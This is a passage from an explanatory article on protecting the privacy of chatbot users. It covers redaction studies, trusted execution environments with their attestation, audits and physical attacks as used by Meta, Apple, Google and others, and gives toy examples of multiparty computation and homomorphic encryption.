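Participants spotted the fact that a model could guess from a text in 48% of cases, when random answers would have been right 40% of the time. Only 8% of participants got all four texts right, and 14% got none. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

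Rewriting was harder still. The researchers ran each new version through a model to see whether it could still make the guess.

| Who rewrote the text | Share of rewrites that blocked the guess |
|---|---|
| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT, with a simple instruction | 50% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, using more general wording | 12% |

The Rescriber figures cover only the 78% of texts in which it found something to change. Over all the texts, its success rates would be about 19% and 9%. The comparison is a little unfair to Rescriber, because it was built to find explicit details and wasn't told which fact to hide, whereas ChatGPT and the participants knew. Asking ChatGPT to clean up a message doesn't keep it private, because the user has to send the original to OpenAI first. But ChatGPT's 50% success rate does suggest that a capable enough local model could beat most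 people at this task.

Most participants reworded the text but left the clue in. One text about turning 30 said that people now "respected me driving them around more". A participant changed this to say that people took the writer more seriously "when I gave them rides", and the model still guessed a taxi driver. ChatGPT removed the driving altogether, which worked. Another text described a ghost in the Munich Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still guessed Munich. The participant instead wrote about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, and the model failed to guess the city.

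In a sample of 124 rewrites, 37% of those that used rewording succeeded, compared with 67% for replacing a detail with something more general and 71% for making the text ambiguous. The researchers chose similar numbers of successes and failures for the sample, so these rates help rank the methods but overstate how often each one works.

The texts were artificial and about strangers, so people may judge their own messages better, or take more care over them. But they may also miss clues in their own messages because those details are so familiar. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) proposes showing users, at the end of a conversation, a summary of what it may reveal. That could teach people what to look for, but it comes too late for that conversation because the provider already has the text. A local program could give the same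 warning before the user presses send. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 ChatGPT users judged guesses from their own chats, and whether they minded depended on more than the guess itself.

### When redaction is worth using

Ganesh and colleagues argue that tools like these can do harm by giving people a false sense of security, so that they share more than they otherwise would. They don't measure whether this happens, but it is plausible, since some users already confide in chatbots because they wrongly believe that medical privacy law covers them. An imperfect tool may still be better than none, as Rescriber's participants removed details that they would otherwise have sent. Such tools could both help and harm, depending on what their labels lead people to believe. For Rescriber, "hides the names it finds" would be a fairer description than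 "makes ChatGPT private", which would be misleading.

Ganesh and colleagues themselves think redaction may suit a person who wants help with the English in casual emails and would rather not send names. The names are incidental, so the tool can remove them with almost no effect on the help. Redaction suits the woman with the lump much less well, because the sensitive part of her message is the question itself. She needs a model that runs on her own device and is good enough to trust on a medical question, or a server that can answer without letting its operator read what she wrote.

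## Run the model on a server its operator cannot read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a provider run a large model on its own machines without being able to read users' messages. The processor encrypts the service's memory and keeps the key inside the chip, so an administrator who copies that memory gets scrambled data. The woman with the lump could send her whole question, including her sister's age at diagnosis, to a model too large to run on any phone.

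To her, though, a TEE looks the same as an ordinary server, so an operator who wanted to read her messages could falsely claim to use a TEE. Her phone needs attestation, which is signed evidence of what software the machine is running, to check the server before sending anything.

### One request, step by step

Suppose she asks her question in Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to Meta's chatbot in WhatsApp. It runs on a system Meta calls Private Processing. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, a request goes through roughly these steps.

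1. **The phone gets an anonymous pass.** WhatsApp obtains a token proving that the request comes from a genuine copy of the app, without showing whose copy it is.
2. **A relay hides the phone's address.** The phone contacts Meta through Fastly, an outside company that removes the IP address. Fastly knows the address but can't read the request. Meta checks the token and picks a server without knowing who is asking.
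3. **The server identifies itself.** The phone sends a random number. The TEE creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and has its AMD processor sign a report. The report covers the software that is running, the public key and the random number.
4. **The phone checks the report.** It confirms that the signature comes from a real AMD chip with recent firmware, and that the key and the random number match. It also confirms that Cloudflare, another outside company, has recorded this software in a log, and that Meta hasn't withdrawn it. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.
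5. **The phone sends the question.** It sets up a temporary key with the TEE and encrypts the message with it. Meta's network carries the message but can't read it.
6. **The model answers.** The TEE decrypts the question in protected memory and passes it over an encrypted channel to an Nvidia graphics chip, which runs the model.
7. **The server discards the question.** It encrypts the answer, returns it and keeps no copy of either.

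If the public key were not tied to the report, a dishonest administrator could forward a genuine report from a real TEE with his own key, and the phone would encrypt the message to him. The random number stops him from reusing an old report.

The system protects users' anonymity less well than the content of their messages. For some features, once Meta has picked a server, the phone sends its messages there directly, and Meta may then see the phone's IP address, though it still can't read the messages.

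### What the phone is checking

The report identifies software by its measurement, a short string that the processor calculates from the software's contents. Changing a single byte changes the string, and nobody can feasibly write a different program that produces the same one. The processor measures the first software to load, including the core of the operating system. That software contains the expected measurement of the next layer and checks that the layer matches before starting it, and the checks continue up to the program that runs the model. The checks miss anything engineers forget to include. After auditing WhatsApp's system, the security firm Trail of Bits advised developers never to trust unmeasured data (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

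The phone also has to verify that a real AMD chip signed the report. AMD builds a unique secret into each processor, and the processor uses that secret to produce a signing key. AMD certifies the key, and WhatsApp contains a copy of AMD's root key so it can check the certificate. Engineers call the starting point of such a chain a hardware root of trust. Every later check depends on it, and no earlier check can verify it.

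If a Meta engineer added a line of code that saved every message, the measurement would change, and phones would refuse to connect because they would find no log entry for it. Meta could have Cloudflare log the altered version too, and phones would then accept it. But the log would show that a new version existed, and Meta has committed to giving eligible researchers the programs it logs, so one of them could find the line. Attestation guarantees that the server runs the logged software, but someone still has to read that software to learn whether it respects privacy. Meta logs the measurements of its models and of the standing instructions it gives them, but doesn't release the models or the instructions to researchers.

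### How the server forgets

In stateless processing, a server keeps nothing from one request to the next. Meta's request-handling program has no database, so the phone sends the earlier conversation again with each new question. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works on similar principles and adds a safeguard in case something reaches the disk by mistake. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers encrypt the disk with a random key and replace it at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable.

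Logs are the most likely source of a leak, because engineers need them to find faults and a careless log entry can contain a user's words. Apple left out general-purpose logging and lets only specified, audited records leave the machine. Meta exports only the kinds of log entry its engineers have approved, and the filter is part of the measured software. Neither company lets staff log in to a running server, even during an outage.

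This addresses human review, which Zou's respondents would pay most to avoid. Private Processing can still run models that classify messages, but they run inside the protected system, which Meta designed so that the company can't infer the results from traffic between machines. The drawback is that Meta's staff can't read dangerous conversations either.

### How the consumer services differ

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that its on-device models can't handle. The servers use Apple's own chips and run a cut-down version of the iPhone's operating system. An iPhone checks that the software on a small subset of the servers appears in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it. Apple designed the log so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, whereas Meta's is a simple list that people must trust Cloudflare to maintain honestly.

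In Apple's original design, Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the data centers, so users who want protection from Apple as the operator still have to trust it as the manufacturer.

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding work. These servers use Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and Titan, a security chip that Google designed. Although Siri requests go to Google's servers, trust is spread more widely there than in Apple's own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* requires attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised, so someone who stole one vendor's signing keys would still need another's. Apple also controls the software, and its devices reject any software it hasn't approved.

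Apple planned to phase in the protections over the summer of 2026, so the earliest requests went to servers that didn't yet have all of them. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's.

Meta first used Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) points out that conversations with Meta's chatbot remained readable on the company's servers until Incognito Chat. Meta launched that mode in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*.

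Web search partly undoes the protection. If the model needs current information, it sends an unencrypted search query to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. The woman's question might become "breast cancer risk sister diagnosed at 38". Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each question to five queries, doesn't attach her identity, and lets her see the queries or turn search off. These measures hide who she is fairly well, unless a query contains something identifying.

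Google's equivalent is Private AI Compute, which it announced in November 2025. Its first uses were Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and summaries in the Recorder app, according to TechInformed. Human reviewers may still see chats with the Gemini chatbot, which was not one of those first uses.

The system combines AMD TEEs with Google's own AI chips, on which Google has blocked administrators from running commands. It differs from Meta's design mainly in attestation. Google's internal systems check each server and give a secret key to those that pass, and the phone connects only to servers that hold such a key. Google publishes the measurements of its server programs, but at launch it had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, though it planned to, according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). Users therefore had to trust Google's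 word more than they would Apple's or Meta's.

Leo, the assistant in the Brave web browser, has an option to use a model that the company NEAR AI runs on its cloud service, which uses Intel and Nvidia hardware. Brave checks the attestation and shows a green label if it passes. The user has to trust Brave's check, but Brave doesn't operate the servers it checks. When Brave announced the option in November 2025, it offered one model, DeepSeek V3.1, in a test version of the browser, according to Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency*. Few lay users would have come across it there.

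| Service | What it handles | Who runs the servers | Who approves the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple Intelligence requests too hard for the device | Apple and, since June 2026, Google | The user's device, against a public log |
| Meta's Private Processing | Incognito Chat, message summaries, writing help | Meta | WhatsApp on the phone, against a log that Cloudflare keeps |
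| Google's Private AI Compute | At launch, Magic Cue and Recorder | Google | Google's internal systems, which give approved servers a key |
| Brave's Leo, with the TEE option | At launch, chats with one model in a test browser | NEAR AI | Brave, which shows the result as a label |

Confer is a complete chatbot built around private processing, from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, Confer encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device creates and stores, and it is open source, so people with the expertise can check the code.

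### Encrypted storage is a separate protection

A chatbot service can encrypt the chats it stores and still read every message while answering it. Lumo, a chatbot from the email company Proton, works this way. Proton uses "zero-access" encryption for saved chats, meaning that it can't open them itself. It also encrypts each new prompt on its way to the service, but Proton controls the servers that run the model, and those servers hold the key. While Lumo is answering, users have to rely on Proton's promise not to keep logs.

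In *Implement TEE-Based Confidential Computing for Lumo Inference*, a post on Proton's feedback site, one user asked the company to close this gap. The user says Proton treats homomorphic encryption, which is far too slow for this purpose, as the only alternative, when TEEs already exist. The criticism is fair if the post reports Proton's argument accurately, but a TEE would make Proton dependent on chip makers, whereas it now runs the service on machines that it alone controls.

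The difference matters to someone who fears a legal demand, like the women in the reproductive health interviews who lived under abortion bans. If a court asked for last month's chats, Proton could hand over only encrypted text. Encrypted storage wouldn't help if a court ordered the company to start recording new chats. Proton's answer is partly legal, since it argues that Lumo's European base protects users from the logging orders that American services can face. A provider with a TEE would have to change its measured software to obey such an order, and the change would appear in the log.

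A TEE alone doesn't protect chats that the provider saves elsewhere in readable form. Incognito Chat avoids this problem because it deletes conversations by default. A service that offers a history also has to store it in a form the provider can't read, or keep it on the user's device.

### What it costs

A TEE can add very little delay. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a private chat system built at Stanford on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics chip. The system attested the chip, encrypted each message and ran the model entirely inside the protected environment. With long inputs and a model as large as Qwen-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, the protection added less than 1% to the response time.

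The result makes sense because encryption takes far less work than running the model. A 10,000-word document is about 60 kilobytes, which a modern processor can encrypt in well under a thousandth of a second, while the model performs billions of calculations for every word. With a small model, the fixed overhead of attestation and encryption makes up a larger share of the total.

Biderman and colleagues tested a single connection to a single chip, whereas a consumer service also has relays and encrypted links between many machines. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia claims "near-native performance" for supported configurations but adds that results depend on the workload. Nvidia has a reason to describe performance favorably because it sells the product.

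Stateless processing may cost the provider more than the encryption does. Ordinary services can save the model's intermediate calculations from a conversation so that the model doesn't have to process earlier messages again. Meta turns this off between requests. In a chat of ten exchanges of 500 words each, the model would process 500 words the first time, 1,000 the second and so on, for a total of 27,500 words instead of 5,000. Models process text much faster than they generate it, so the user would notice a slightly longer wait in a long chat, but the provider pays for the extra computing.

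### What the design takes on trust

Users first have to trust the chip maker, because a phone would accept a fake TEE if AMD signed a false report or someone stole its keys. Meta's threat model excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers for this reason. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that reviewed the WhatsApp system, concluded that the system's guarantees depend mainly on AMD's and Nvidia's technology. NCC Group also had to assume that Meta doesn't secretly cooperate with Fastly or Cloudflare, since together they could single out a user.

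AMD also did not design its technology to stop certain attacks. In the best known, a program on the same machine works out secrets by watching how the protected software uses shared parts of the processor. In Google's data centres, Apple responds by controlling the software outside the TEE too. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built open-source software for the host machines, so outsiders can inspect that layer as well.

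Attackers with physical access to the server are harder to guard against. When it announced Private Processing, Meta (2025) acknowledged that researchers have repeatedly bypassed TEE protections and that physical attacks may defeat them. The H100 chips Meta uses don't encrypt their own memory or the links between chips. Meta argues that an attacker would struggle to tap these connections because they are so fast and the tools for tapping them are scarce. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Apple's servers at Google use, can encrypt the links between chips.

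According to its brief, Google relies on keeping attackers out of its buildings and on relays that hide who sent each request. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might get hold of a server and read what passes through it. It photographs its servers' components at high resolution before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the servers reach the data centre. Apple also makes sure that the attacker can't direct a chosen person's requests to the compromised server.

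That last defence works much better against an attacker looking for a particular woman's messages than against one who will take anyone's. Suppose an attacker can read one request in every 10,000, and she sends ten a day. Over a year, the chance that at least one of hers is exposed is about 31%. The message would arrive without her name or IP address, so the attacker could identify her only from the text, which might be possible if it named her manager and her school.

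The user still has to trust the software. A TEE hides data from the machine's operator, but the program inside has to read the data, and a mistake in that program could expose it. She also has to trust Meta, because WhatsApp runs the checks on her phone and Meta writes the code that should refuse to connect when a check fails.

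## Check the server's claim on the user's behalf

The woman with the lump can't check an attestation report herself. She would have to verify AMD's signature, find the software's measurement in a log, and work out whether that software handles her words safely. WhatsApp lets users generate a report of the attestations their phone has received, but Daniel Kahn Gillmor, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, expects most never will. The few who do will see a list of long strings that means little to them.

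Others have to check the server's claim for her: the app on her phone, the people who keep and read the public log, independent researchers, and auditors hired by the provider.

### What each checker can miss

The app checks every connection without any effort from the user, but it tests only what its developers thought to test. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an app can verify a genuine server and still encrypt the user's data for a different, compromised machine. The evidence shows which software a server is running, but it doesn't adequately prove that the app's connection ends at that server. The researchers tested seven ways of linking the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. According to a draft at the IETF, which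 sets technical standards for the internet, one of the seven is the random number that Meta uses.

SC Media names Meta's system among those affected, but the security advisory it cites is for another product, Cocos AI, according to *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*. The researchers recommend tying the evidence to a secret that only the two ends of the finished connection share. Trail of Bits gave developers similar advice after auditing WhatsApp.

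A public log works only if everyone sees the same one and somebody reads it. Meta defends relying on Cloudflare by arguing that both companies would have to collude to cheat. It also plans to let outsiders verify entries mathematically.

Independent researchers can inspect the logged software, but Meta gives them mostly compiled programs, which are much harder to understand than source code. Publishing the source would help most if the builds were reproducible, meaning that anyone could compile the source and get the same measurement. Otherwise, researchers can't be sure that the server runs the published source. Gillmor says that language models are hard to audit even under good conditions, and asks who will pay for the work.

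Auditors hired by the provider usually get much better access, but they work for a few weeks on one version, and the provider decides what they look at.

### The audit of WhatsApp's system

Meta hired Trail of Bits to review Private Processing before launch, and the firm published the lessons in April 2026. The full report is *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). Six consultants did a combined 12 weeks of work in February 2025, with two weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had the source code and access to working servers, and assumed an attacker inside Meta who could physically reach the machines.

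They found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, and later spent another five working days reviewing Meta's fixes. Meta had fully fixed 16 issues, including six high-severity ones and all four medium-severity ones. It had partly fixed four more, including the other two high-severity ones. It had not fixed the other eight, three of which were low-severity and five of which the auditors classed as informational.

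The auditors found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing or that the servers kept it afterwards. But several of the high-severity flaws would have let an insider get around the protection while the phone's checks still passed.

One of these involved a file of settings that the server read after measuring its software, so the measurement didn't cover it. An insider could have used the file to make the server run extra software, for example to copy every message. The measurement would still have matched the log, so the woman's phone would have connected as usual. Meta now strictly limits what the file can contain. The auditors also found that the measurement left out the description of the machine's hardware that the server reads when it starts. Meta now includes it.

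Another flaw was that the attestation report did not show when the server had made it. Someone who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys, then used them indefinitely to run a fake server that every WhatsApp phone would trust. Meta's fix is the random number that the phone now sends.

These are the two high-severity issues that Meta only partly fixed:

- **Which chips count.** WhatsApp didn't check that a report came from one of Meta's own machines, so a key extracted from some other AMD chip might have been enough to impersonate a server. Meta now lists its machines in an outside log, but outsiders can't confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips on the list.
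- **Reproducible builds.** Meta has moved more of the system to open-source software, but researchers still can't rebuild all of it and compare the result.

The audit also had gaps. The consultants didn't test physical attacks, examine the software of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or Nvidia, or review the filter that keeps users' words out of engineers' logs. They assessed message summaries 15 months before Incognito Chat launched. Much of the infrastructure is probably the same, but the audit alone can't show whether the chatbot itself is secure.

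NCC Group, the other firm that reviewed the system, spent 115 person-days on it in the first half of 2025 (*Public Report*, 2025). heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 flaws across the two audits. Trail of Bits expects other TEE services to have similar flaws. A service with no published audit probably has undocumented flaws of its own.

### What it takes to attack the hardware

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several cheap physical attacks on TEEs, each using a small device attached to the server's memory. Two from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which followed in October 2025, works on the current type, and it also undermines Nvidia's protection for graphics chips because that protection depends on the main processor's, according to SecurityWeek. The newest attack is *DDRop*, which De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026)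 disclosed in September.

Two other recent attacks need no device in the memory. ETH Zurich researchers describe one in *Mior* (2026), and the other, Skyfall, comes from a team at ETH Zurich and Google. The Hacker News covers both in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access to the server's main circuit board | Under €50, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind it |
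| TEE.fail (2025) | About three minutes inside the server, and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit, and control of the server's system software | $159, not counting research and labour |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the server's system software, including the part that starts the machine | No special device in the memory |
| Skyfall (2026) | Control of the software that runs the server's virtual machines | No special device in the memory |

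The attack costs little, so what protects users is the difficulty of getting access to the server. An outsider would have to get into a guarded data centre, open the right server and take control of its system software. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in guarded data centres resist physical attacks better for this reason. But the guards don't protect users from the operator, who employs them, owns the servers and runs the servers' software.

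The chip makers' threat models don't cover this case. AMD's designers assume that whoever runs the server's system software may be hostile, but that whoever houses the server won't physically tamper with it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, notes that these are typically the same company. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that after TEE.fail, AMD announced that it planned no fix because physical attacks were out of scope. Intel (2025) took the same position. The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he writes that physical access is exactly the threat this technology is supposed to stop.

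Schneier's complaint is fair when a company tells users that not even its own staff can read their messages. A TEE guarantees that administrators can't read the messages through software, but users still largely have to trust the operator not to physically open the server to get at them.

The operator might not act by choice. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and physical access that law enforcement or a government compels. Compelled access would worry the women in the reproductive health interviews who feared prosecution. Forged attestation is more serious than one compromised server, since it lets a server with altered software pass as an approved one. DDRop can forge attestation on Intel's TEEs. Apple requires a second vendor's hardware to attest to the server too, so a forged Intel report alone should not be enough in its system.

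Mior, an attack on AMD processors, can also produce false attestation reports. It succeeded in all 1,000 attempts to read and change protected memory. The researchers tested one recent chip and think two older generations may be vulnerable. AMD's technology is meant to stop attacks like Mior, unlike the physical attacks, so AMD is fixing it. The first updates for Mior and Skyfall are dated 12 August 2026, and AMD planned to send server makers more in November and December. Users benefit only after the provider installs the updates and the app rejects servers without them.

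That rejection can still fail. WhatsApp used to accept a server's own report of which security updates it had, and since the audit it has checked that report against a certificate from AMD. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that on one AMD generation, Milan, an attacker can extract the secret behind a chip's signing keys, so an out-of-date chip can pass as updated. A service may have to refuse all Milan chips.

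### Does server AI belong in encrypted messaging?

Better engineering would not satisfy every critic. Gillmor argues in his ACLU article that end-to-end encryption exists so that people don't have to trust the company that carries their messages. If Meta could always be trusted, he argues, cryptography would be unnecessary. But Meta may face hackers, legal orders and political pressure, and it has physical access to its own servers. He also points to WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" setting, which stops everyone in a chat from using its messages for AI features, as an implicit admission that those features leak data. That argument is weak because a company can offer cautious users an extra setting without admitting that the ordinary one is unsafe.

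Gillmor would prefer any such AI to run on the user's device, though he has doubts about that too. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which he wrote as dkg, he asks what happens if an AI summary leads someone to misunderstand a friend.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, takes a similar view. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the device, but they question whether TEEs solve the problem for AI that runs on servers. EFF wants AI features in encrypted apps to have an accessible off switch and AI built into phones to ask for consent before reading encrypted conversations. Signal has gone further. Since November 2026, its mobile apps have tried by default to block AI agents from reading chats (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*).

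Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, a study by cryptographers, AI researchers and lawyers, start from a strict definition of end-to-end encryption, under which outsiders can't learn even the first letter of a message. They recommend four things:

1. Companies should not train shared models on encrypted messages.
2. AI features should run on the device where possible. If they use a server, no third party should be able to see or use the messages, and the server should use them only to fulfil that user's requests.
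3. A company should not claim end-to-end encryption without qualification if it lets a third party use message content by default.
4. AI features should generally be off until people choose to turn them on.

In a shorter article, *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, Knodel and Fábrega (2025) conclude that TEEs don't meet the definition. They also call TEEs a substantial improvement over processing readable text and say TEEs may be suitable outside encrypted messaging.

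Meta replies that people can have both. It presents Private Processing as optional, says that nobody, including the company, can access the messages, and invites independent researchers to verify this. Some of the evidence supports Meta, which paid for two audits, published the results and fixed most of the serious flaws before launch. But the physical attacks show that its claim that nobody can access the messages is too strong.

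In an interview reported by Constantin (2026) in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*, Moxie Marlinspike defended private AI by arguing that an ordinary chatbot feels like a private conversation but is really "a huge group chat". He objects to companies scoring what users type and sending the worst to human reviewers, and would rather they monitored the models. In March 2026 he announced that he would help bring the technology of Confer, his own chatbot, to Meta's AI. In the post, quoted by Muffett in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, he compared this to his work on encrypting WhatsApp ten years earlier. Marlinspike has a stake in the outcome, but his point about ordinary chatbots matches how OpenAI and Google describe their own human review.

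Much of this disagreement is about what to compare a TEE with. When the woman asks a chatbot about a lump, the usual alternative is a server that the provider can read, so even an imperfect TEE makes her safer. When she messages her sister, the alternative is a system in which no server can read anything, so adding a TEE makes them both somewhat less safe. Marlinspike is mostly right about the first case, and Gillmor about the second.

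Messaging also involves other people's consent, because when one member of a group asks for a summary, everyone's messages go to the server. Meta has announced Side Chat, which will let someone consult its AI privately within an existing conversation, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*. The person who opens Side Chat chooses to use it, but others in the conversation can block it with Advanced Chat Privacy only if that setting covers Side Chat and they know about the setting.

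### A checklist for evaluators

Someone choosing a service for non-technical users can ask the provider the following questions. Published software and a shared log matter most, because without them nobody outside the provider can check its claims.

1. **Does the app check every connection and refuse to send if a check fails?** Ask how it ties the evidence to the connection. Since Sardar's research, a random number from the phone is not a sufficient answer.

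2. **Can outsiders get the exact software that the servers run?** The best answer is full source code with reproducible builds. Finished programs are second best. Ask for a maximum delay between a new version's entry in the log and its release. Hess and colleagues suggest that if a company must keep a security fix quiet for a while, an outside reviewer should examine the change and publicly report the result.

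3. **Do all users share one log?** Nobody should be able to remove an entry or show different people different versions, and the app should reject any software that isn't listed. Ask who keeps the log and whether anyone else can verify it.

4. **Does anyone actually read the log?** Look for a reward programme for researchers who find flaws, and for free tools that let them download and run the logged software. Hess and colleagues recommended such tools to Meta.

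5. **Has an outside firm audited this product?** Check that the audit covers the feature people will use, and how old it is. Read the list of fixes as well as the summary. The summary of the WhatsApp audit counts three flaws in the log as resolved, but its appendix marks one of them as unresolved.

6. **What does the provider do when someone finds a hardware flaw?** It should state how quickly it installs updates and when the app will start rejecting servers without them. It also needs an answer on physical attacks, since AMD and Intel treat them as out of scope.

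7. **How does the provider control its machines?** Look for a published list of approved chips, records of who has handled them, and seals that show tampering. Requirements that hardware from a second vendor also vouch for each server are a good sign, as is an outside observer who checks the machines when they arrive.

8. **If the feature works on messages between people, who agreed to it?** It should be off until someone turns it on, and the other people in the conversation should be able to block it.

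## Compute on data that stays encrypted

A TEE has to decrypt the user's message before the model can work on it, so anyone who gets past the chip's protection can read the message. Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption remove that step. No single server holds the readable message, so a technician who opens a machine finds only meaningless numbers. Both methods need far more network traffic or computing power than ordinary processing, and for a chatbot the difference is still very large.

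### Splitting a number between two servers

The simplest kind of secure multiparty computation splits each number into random pieces and gives each server one piece. Suppose a health app wants to know the total number of days two women waited for a scan, without learning how long either waited. One waited 23 days and the other 45. Two servers, A and B, add modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of each result.

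1. The first woman's phone picks a random number, 61, and sends it to server A. It sends 62 to server B, because 61 + 62 = 123, which ends in 23.
2. The second woman's phone sends 90 to A and 55 to B, because 90 + 55 = 145, which ends in 45.
3. Server A adds its two numbers and gets 151, so it keeps 51. Server B gets 117 and keeps 17.
4. The servers publish 51 and 17, which add up to 68, the right total.

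Server A holds 61, which fits any waiting time. If server B holds 62, the wait is 23 days, and if B holds 63, it is 24 days. A can't narrow this down, however much computing power it has.

Multiplying by a number that both servers know is just as easy. To triple 23, A turns 61 into 183 and keeps 83, B turns 62 into 186 and keeps 86, and the pieces add up to 169, which ends in 69. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because each server holds only part of each. The usual solution is to give the servers pieces of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *c* in advance. Suppose *a* is 15 and *b* is 21, so *c* is 315, or 15 modulo 100. To multiply the secrets 7 and 8, the servers jointly compute and reveal 7 − 15 and 8 − 21, which are 92 and 87 modulo 100. They learn nothing about the secrets from these differences, because *a* and *b* are random. The product is then *c* + 92*b*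 + 87*a* + 92 × 87, which ends in 56, and each server can compute its piece of that alone.

But the servers had to exchange messages to reveal 92 and 87, and they need a new *a*, *b* and *c* for each multiplication. A language model does an enormous number of these multiplications for each word. In *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, a tutorial for database researchers, Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) note that this communication makes such systems hard to scale.

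The other difficulty is that the servers must not pool their data. If A and B combine the first woman's 61 and 62, they recover her 23 days. A chatbot provider would have to find a second company to run half of the computation. The mathematics guarantees that one company alone learns nothing, but the user would have to trust that there are really two companies and that they keep their data separate. A court could also order both to hand over their pieces.

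### One server that can't read what it computes

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. A toy version with small numbers shows how it works, and why it is slow.

The woman's phone has a secret key, 1,001. To encrypt a bit, it takes a random multiple of 1,001 and adds a small odd number if the bit is 1 or a small even number if it is 0. To decrypt, it divides by 1,001 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. A 1 might become 52 × 1,001 + 7, or 52,059, one time and 37 × 1,001 + 5, or 37,042, another time.

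The server, which doesn't have the key, multiplies the two encrypted numbers and gets 1,928,369,478. The phone divides that by 1,001 and finds a remainder of 35. The remainder is odd, so the answer is 1, which is correct because 1 × 1 = 1.

The small numbers, 7 and 5, are called noise. Without them, both encrypted values would be multiples of 1,001, and anyone could work out the key by finding their common factor. But noise grows with every operation. Adding the two values would have given a noise of 12, and multiplying them gave 35. If the server now multiplies the result by itself, the noise becomes 1,225. Because this is more than 1,001, the remainder is 224, an even number, so the phone decrypts a 0 instead of the correct 1.

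Encrypted AI mostly uses a scheme called CKKS, which processes long lists of decimal numbers at once and accepts a small error in the answer. Each piece of encrypted data can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row. To allow more, the server has to refresh the data with a procedure called bootstrapping, which doesn't decrypt it. According to Lim and colleagues, bootstrapping often takes up most of the time needed to run a language model on encrypted data.

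### Why the non-linear steps are expensive

A neural network alternates between linear and non-linear steps. In the linear steps, it multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds the results. CKKS does this fairly well because it can add, multiply and shift numbers along a list, and a weighted sum uses only one multiplication from the budget. The non-linear steps involve other functions, such as exponentials and division. The network needs them because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

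CKKS can't calculate an exponential or a division directly, so engineers approximate both with additions and multiplications. Softmax, a step in language models, uses an exponential and a division. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score in a list, then divides each result by the total, which gives shares that add up to 1. These shares determine how much weight the model gives each earlier word.

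To approximate the exponential, the server can divide the score by 128, add 1, and square the result seven times. For a score of 1, this gives 2.708, while the exact answer is 2.718. To approximate the division, it can start with a guess and improve it. For one quarter, a guess of 0.2 gives 0.2 × (2 − 4 × 0.2) = 0.24, and applying the same formula to 0.24 gives 0.2496. Each improvement takes two multiplications in a row. One softmax can therefore use up about a dozen multiplications in a row, compared with one for a weighted sum, and the model needs a softmax in every layer. The exponential also makes very low scores so small that they are lost in the noise.

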